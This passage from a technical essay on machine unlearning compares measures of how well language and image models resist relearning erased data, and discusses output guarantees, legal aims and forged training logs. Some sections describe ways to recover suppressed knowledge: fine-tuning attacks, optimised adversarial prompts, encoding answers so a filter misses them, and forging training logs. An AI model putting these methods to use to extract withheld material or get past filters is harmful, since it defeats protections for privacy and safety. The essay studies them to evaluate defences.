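L_r(θ) − γ‖θ − θ_original‖

where γ sets the reward for distance. Another method added random noise to every weight and then fine-tuned on the retain set. Both were much more resistant than the earlier methods. Adding TAR to an unlearned classifier gave no extra protection, whereas adding the distance term usually did.

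A third method, designed to raise the loss halfway between the old and new weights, created a high barrier there but moved the weights less, and it resisted relearning less well on CIFAR-10. That makes distance a better predictor of resistance than barrier height. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on test images, and when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the same settings on a larger network, the distance term no longer protected it against relearning.

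There are also reasons to doubt that distance from the original model itself causes resistance to relearning. Two networks trained on the same full dataset from different random starts usually end up far apart, even though both have learned everything in it. In the three-number model with facts A and B, the suppressor lies 6 units from the original and the eraser only 1.4, so distance would wrongly rank the suppressor as more resistant.

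A developer can even increase the distance without changing what the model does. Multiplying both stored values by 10 and dividing w by 10 gives h = 10 and w = 0.6. The product w·h is still 6, so every answer stays the same, but the weights have moved 13.8 units. The same rescaling works in real networks when the function between two layers only sets negative values to zero, because scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor cancels out. Reordering the neurons inside a layer, together with their connections, also moves the weights a long way, but it doesn't change even future training, so the model would relearn exactly as fast as before.

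*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses changes of this kind to try to stop an attacker who holds both the original and the unlearned model from working out which data the developer removed. The method looks for changes that preserve predictions on the retain set, increase the distance and shrink the forget-set gradients. That may be useful for privacy, but it shows that neither a large distance nor a small gradient, which SAM rewards, implies erasure.

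Scaling up the weights might also explain some of the resistance that Siddiqui and colleagues found. Their networks normalise the output of most layers, so multiplying such a layer's weights by a constant barely affects its output. Larger weights change proportionally less at each step, which slows fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues ran the relearning attack at a learning rate of 0.00001. Trying much higher rates would show whether the knowledge was gone or only slower to recover.

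### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose a measure that depends on where the update falls. Consider a weight W_ij that multiplies the j-th input of a layer. Let f_j be the typical size of that input on forget text and r_j its size on retain text. The weight's importance to each kind of text is

F_ij = |W_ij| f_j/r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| r_j/f_j

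(with a small constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by 0). Let D hold the squared change in every weight. The forget-retain alignment gap, FRAG, is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no large entries in common.

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as large on forget text as on retain text, and the second weight's input is four times as large on retain text as on forget text. Then F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Updating only the first weight scores 0.94, while updating both weights equally scores 0 regardless of the size of the update.

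The gradient on a weight W_ij contains the weight's input as a factor, so fine-tuning on retain text hardly changes a weight whose input is near 0 on that text. An edit to such a weight therefore survives the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument weakens when the attacker also has forget text, which activates those inputs again.

They therefore tested the measure against the stronger attack, which fine-tunes on forget and retain text together. The 30 checkpoints came from five unlearning methods, three sizes of TOFU forget set and two Llama models. The table gives rank correlations with the amount of forgotten text that returned. A good predictor of resistance should have a correlation close to −1.

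| Checkpoints | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 1-billion-parameter model | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All except their own pruning method (24) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG clearly tracks recovery better than distance does here, and the last row shows that this doesn't depend on the method Chen and colleagues designed around FRAG. It is less useful for comparing ordinary fine-tuning methods. On the smaller model, NPO, gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU have average scores of 0.000, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. Average recovery should fall as the score rises, but it increases in the same order, from 0.205 to 0.637. Averages can hide a pattern among individual checkpoints, and Chen and colleagues say FRAG ranks these methods only coarsely. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between pruning and fine-tuning,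 or from differences between forget sets.

FRAG would be easy to satisfy as a training target. Because a cosine doesn't depend on magnitude, shrinking the right weights by 1% scores the same as deleting them. Strengthening those weights by 1% also scores the same, because squaring the change removes its sign.

### Pruning the forget-critical weights

Chen and colleagues don't train on the score. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets the chosen weights to zero, which settles the size of the change. Within each row of a weight matrix it ranks the weights by

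S_ij = rank(F_ij) − β rank(R_ij) + λ rank(|W_ij|)

and deletes a fixed share of those with the highest scores. Increasing β protects weights that matter for retain text.

The next table shows the results on the smaller Llama model. Extraction strength measures how readily a model completes the true answers word for word, and utility summarises its remaining abilities. Arrows show the change after fine-tuning on forget and retain text.

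| Method | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 → 0.597 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 → 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 → 0.601 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 → 0.463 |
| FRP, β = 0.15 | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.494 → 0.526 |

With β = 0, pruning comes closest to the reference on forgotten text, but it loses about a third of the reference's utility. With β = 0.15, its utility is close to NPO's, and an attack still recovers less of the forgotten text. However, fine-tuning restored NPO's and RMU's utility to the reference's level but left both pruned models well short of it. Some of FRP's resistance may therefore come from a general loss of capacity, which would slow the relearning of anything.

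FRP also substantially reduced general capability in a larger model. Chen and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 42.9% after pruning and 41.7% after fine-tuning on retain text, whereas RMU's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But the pruned model scored 66.8% on MMLU, compared with 78.2% for RMU.

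### Matching the reference's relearning speed

TAR, SAM and the convergence delay all reward resistance to relearning without limit, but a retrained reference isn't especially resistant. It can learn the forgotten material from new text as any competent model would, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yong and colleagues, most references relearned a missing class from five images. A model that can't be taught a fact therefore differs from the reference, as does one that recovers the fact instantly. Rewarding the slowest possible relearning repeats the mistake of rewarding the lowest possible likelihood, and training can achieve this slow relearning through over-suppression, damage or a block on the whole topic.

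The standard that Siddiqui and colleagues set refers to the reference but is one-sided: after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model should recover no more than the reference does. A two-sided loss would also penalise recovering less:

L_match(θ) = Σ_a [log p(B; θ_a) − log p(B; θ_a^ref)]²

Each a is a simulated attack that uses fact A but not B, and θ_a and θ_a^ref are the unlearned model and the reference after that attack. In the three-number model, the eraser behaves like the reference and scores 0 when the attack trains all the numbers. The suppressor scores 3.2, and the model with w = −2, which beat the eraser on the look-ahead loss, scores 1.2.

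Without a retrained reference, invented facts can again serve as a rough substitute. Let C be a fact that the model was never trained on, with a stored value of 0. After fine-tuning on A, the suppressor gives B a probability of 0.81 and C a probability of 0.37. The model with w = −2 gives B 0.046 and C 0.37, so the forgotten fact is less likely than an unknown one. The two probabilities match only in the eraser, where both are 0.137. The developer can also train the model on C directly and measure how long it takes to learn. If C takes as long to learn as the forgotten facts take to relearn, but both take far longer than C did before unlearning, the model has become hard to train.

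The target should be a range because references differ. Three of the ten that Yong and colleagues trained never relearned the missing class to the required accuracy.

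## When is control of the outputs enough?

Relearning tests assume that someone can fine-tune the model, but most people who use a language model can only send prompts and read responses. A stored fact that never reaches the output makes no difference to them, so for them it hardly matters that output-likelihood losses can't detect it.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) defend a version of this objection in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal private facts about them to a model that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

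### A guarantee about outputs

Their definition begins with a criterion for outputs, such as whether an answer is correct. Let a be 1 if an output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An unlearned model must satisfy

P_retain(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α

P_forget(a = 0) ≥ β

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of retain questions correctly and at most 1% of forget questions. The definition doesn't involve weights or a retrained reference, and it allows any mechanism, including a filter that checks responses before users see them.

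An owner can test such a claim by sampling. Suppose the owner draws 300 forget questions at random from those that users ask, and the model answers none of them correctly. A model that leaked 1% of the time would pass this test with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The owner can therefore claim a leak rate below 1% with 95% confidence, without retraining anything.

But the claim covers only questions like those in the sample. Someone who wants the answer will look for unusual prompts and try repeatedly. Even if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts can break the assumption that test prompts resemble real ones, and point to statistical methods that allow for such shifts.

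The second condition has to be reversed if the criterion gives better outputs higher scores. The paper suggests that such a criterion could measure privacy leaks or toxicity. If a = 1 means that a response reveals nothing private, for example, the condition as written requires at least 99% of responses on the forget set to reveal something private.

### Small weight changes and large ones

Alkhatib and colleagues mainly argue against judging unlearned models by how close their weights are to those of a retrained reference model. In the function f(x) = a·b·x, with a = 1,000 and x = 1, raising b by only 0.01 raises the output by 10. To show the same effect in real image classifiers, they reversed the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, changing the full weight vector by at most 2% of its length.

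| Model | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Images with a different top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 11.9 | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.3 | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 34.1% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 71.4 | 94.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.9 | 99.1% |

These changes are small only relative to the whole network. For ConvNeXt-T, each first-layer weight had a 50% chance of changing sign. Reversing a weight moves it by twice its size, so reversing a random half of the weights moves the layer by about 2√0.5, or 1.4, times its length. The experiment still shows that total distance is a poor measure, because it doesn't show where the change occurred.

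For the opposite case, Alkhatib and colleagues cite earlier work on how networks with many more weights than they need can have very different weights but produce the same activations on every test example. This is another reason not to rely on the distance between weights, but the differences can still matter. In the three-number model, the suppressor and the eraser give the same outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning.

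Alkhatib and colleagues go too far when they claim that even certified indistinguishability from retraining guarantees nothing about outputs. The standard definition compares the probabilities with which unlearning and retraining produce any given set T of models:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. T can be the set of models that reveal a certain phone number when asked. If 2% of retrained models would do so, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most 2.3% of unlearned models would. Closeness between these probability distributions does carry over to outputs, although closeness between two particular weight vectors may not.

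The paper's most persuasive objection is that this guarantee is only as good as the reference. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw recognisable pictures of SpongeBob and Darth Vader. The paper also reports that retraining an ImageNet classifier without some images lowered its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. Yet when a standard procedure listed the plausible labels for each image, the share of lists that missed the right label rose only from 6% to 8%. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence, because a longer list is more likely to include the right label and the comparison doesn't give the lengths.

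### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

*Position* defends the retrained reference against this kind of objection. It reserves "machine unlearning" for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one trained without a precisely specified forget set. If the retrained model can still give an answer because the information also appears in its training data, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it too. Requiring the model to withhold that answer may be sensible, but it is a policy on outputs rather than unlearning.

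The paper's main example is a model trained without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. The trained model's owner could teach it to refuse every problem in that dataset, and an output test on those problems would show complete forgetting. But the model might still be better at mathematics in general because of the data. If a model retrained without the data would lack that improvement, unlearning should remove it.

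*Position* classifies gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, groups them with methods intended to remove knowledge, but concludes that gradient-ascent methods mostly suppress it in practice. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether to classify a method by its aim or its effect.

A stricter definition doesn't by itself rule out suppression. *Position* allows the distance from the reference model to be measured on behaviour, so a model that only suppresses the knowledge would meet the definition if its outputs matched the reference's. The paper addresses much of this problem by also recommending recovery tests, such as fine-tuning both models and comparing them.

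### Different laws, different aims

The choice between removal and suppression depends on why someone wants the model to forget. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice for privacy, copyright and safety.

In privacy cases, the complaint may be that a company used someone's data without consent. Suppressing the model's outputs doesn't address this, because the company has still used the data. Retraining without the data may resolve the complaint, even if the model can infer something about the person from other people's data, provided those people consented. Other privacy rules concern what the public can see. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to suppress certain search results within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. How the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained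 models is still debated.

Copyright disputes often depend on whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work. Removing every unlicensed picture of Mickey Mouse from the training data may not stop a model from producing similar images, because people's own holiday photographs also show the character. A guarantee about outputs addresses this aim more directly, but no program can reliably apply the legal test of similarity, so Alkhatib and colleagues' definition would lack a dependable criterion. A filter also needs information about Mickey Mouse's appearance to block him, so the complete system still holds that information.

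Harmless facts can add up to a dangerous capability. A model could work out the formula of a toxic molecule from school chemistry, and removing all of it would be excessive. A user can also paste missing information into a prompt and ask the model to explain it, so even complete erasure doesn't guarantee safe outputs.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that suppression is often what the parties really care about. They add that it can't replace removal where a law explicitly requires removal.

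### Why weights can't prove that data was unused

Compliance with a law that requires removal is hard to prove. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights alone cannot show whether a model was trained on particular data, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and learns to predict an average by minimising (θ − y)²/2. The average gradient is θ − 5 on both the batch {4, 6} and the batch {3, 7}. An owner who trained on the first batch could therefore claim to have used the second, and every later value of θ would be consistent with that claim.

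For real networks, the owner would present a log of the weights and data at each training step. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts small differences, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues forged such a log by replacing each batch that contained the forgotten data. For each replacement, they drew many batches from the remaining data and chose the one whose update was closest to the original. The owner could then claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can prove only that they followed, under outside scrutiny, a suitable procedure.

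Later work suggests that forging a log is harder than this implies. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing attacks leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than those from ordinary hardware differences, so a careful verifier would notice them. They suspect that finding exact substitutes among valid training examples may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under an assumption about the data, examples drawn at random rather than engineered for the purpose almost never work as substitutes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system for verifying unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing the data. The system also includes defences against two known forging methods.

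These replies make training logs more trustworthy, but the weights alone are still not sufficient evidence. The original argument also doesn't show that recoverable knowledge is impossible to measure. Whether a company used some data depends on the model's history, while what someone can recover from the model depends on its present weights and the methods they try. If two histories lead to the same weights, relearning will be equally fast after either one.

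Whether information can be recovered from a model does not settle whether the model was trained on the deleted data. Suppose someone's phone number appeared in a deleted email and also on a public web page. A model retrained without the email may still give the number, because it was on the web page. Another company could train on the email and later damage the weights so badly that nobody can recover anything from them, even though the company did use the data.

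The problem of proof affects relearning tests only because the auditor must know the training history of the retrained reference, though not that of the model under test. If a dishonest owner supplies a reference that was secretly trained on the forget set, both models will relearn quickly and the model under test will wrongly pass. The auditor should therefore train the reference or supervise its training.

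Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that faithfully imitating retraining can also endanger the privacy of people whose data remain.

### A model behind an interface

If users can only send prompts, and the owner controls the weights and all fine-tuning, the owner needs a guarantee that users can't obtain the forgotten material, even with repeated attempts and carefully designed prompts.

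An output-likelihood loss can in principle provide this. These users cannot distinguish two models that give the same probabilities after every possible prompt, so a loss with a suitable target on all prompts would cover everything they could observe. Dingeto's criterion for erasure, which requires that no prompt can recover the knowledge, also fits this setting.

In practice the loss covers only some prompts, so the coverage gap described earlier remains. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models unlearned with gradient ascent answered complete TOFU questions incorrectly but answered correctly when given only part of the question. In another study they cite, attackers without access to the weights recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially optimised text to prompts. The owner can add filters and limit repeated attempts. If the interface displays token probabilities,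 the target must also avoid over-suppression, which could reveal the unlearning.

The guarantee applies only to the version the owner tested. Rounding the weights to save memory or fine-tuning them later, even on harmless data, can bring suppressed text back, so the owner needs to test each new version. The guarantee no longer holds if someone steals the weights.

### A hosted model that customers can fine-tune

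Some companies keep the weights on their own servers but let customers fine-tune a copy. The guarantee then has to hold after any fine-tuning the service permits. Siddiqui and colleagues' standard is reasonable here because a customer may upload the forgotten material itself. Under that standard, fine-tuning should recover no more from the unlearned model than the same fine-tuning would from the retrained reference.

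An output-likelihood loss computed before fine-tuning can't provide this guarantee, even if it covers every prompt, because models with the same outputs can relearn at very different speeds. The customer may also restore the knowledge without intending to. Ren and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on related but harmless data restored supposedly forgotten knowledge.

The company still has more control than it would after releasing the weights. It can limit the learning rate and the number of steps, which leaves fewer attacks to simulate during unlearning. It can also test each customer's copy after training, apply suppression again and keep a filter in front of it. Each copy is then a separate model behind an interface, with its own output guarantee.

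Whether controlling the outputs is enough depends on how well the tests cover the customer's prompts. A customer could train a copy of the model to answer in a private code that the filter doesn't recognise. Erasing the unwanted answers before fine-tuning would offer better protection, because the copy would no longer have them to encode.

### Released weights

Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, read its hidden activations or change its weights directly. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open model can't enforce a filter by itself, because a filter is part of the surrounding system. Whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

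The guarantee from the hosted setting now has to hold against any method of recovery, not only the fine-tuning that a service permits. For dangerous knowledge, the developer should also ask how hard it would be to teach the reference model the same material from public sources. If this is easy, even perfect erasure gives little protection.

As with the hosted model, an output-likelihood loss can't provide the guarantee. Training on such a loss may still happen to erase something, as gradient difference apparently did with the invented birthdays, but the evidence for that comes from a relearning test.

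Alkhatib and colleagues accept much of this. They describe protection against people who reconstruct training data from the weights as necessary and complementary to output control. Their case for putting outputs first is therefore strongest for models whose owners keep control of the weights.

The developer also has to get this right before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If the original weights are already public, applying unlearning to a later version won't stop anyone from using the originals.
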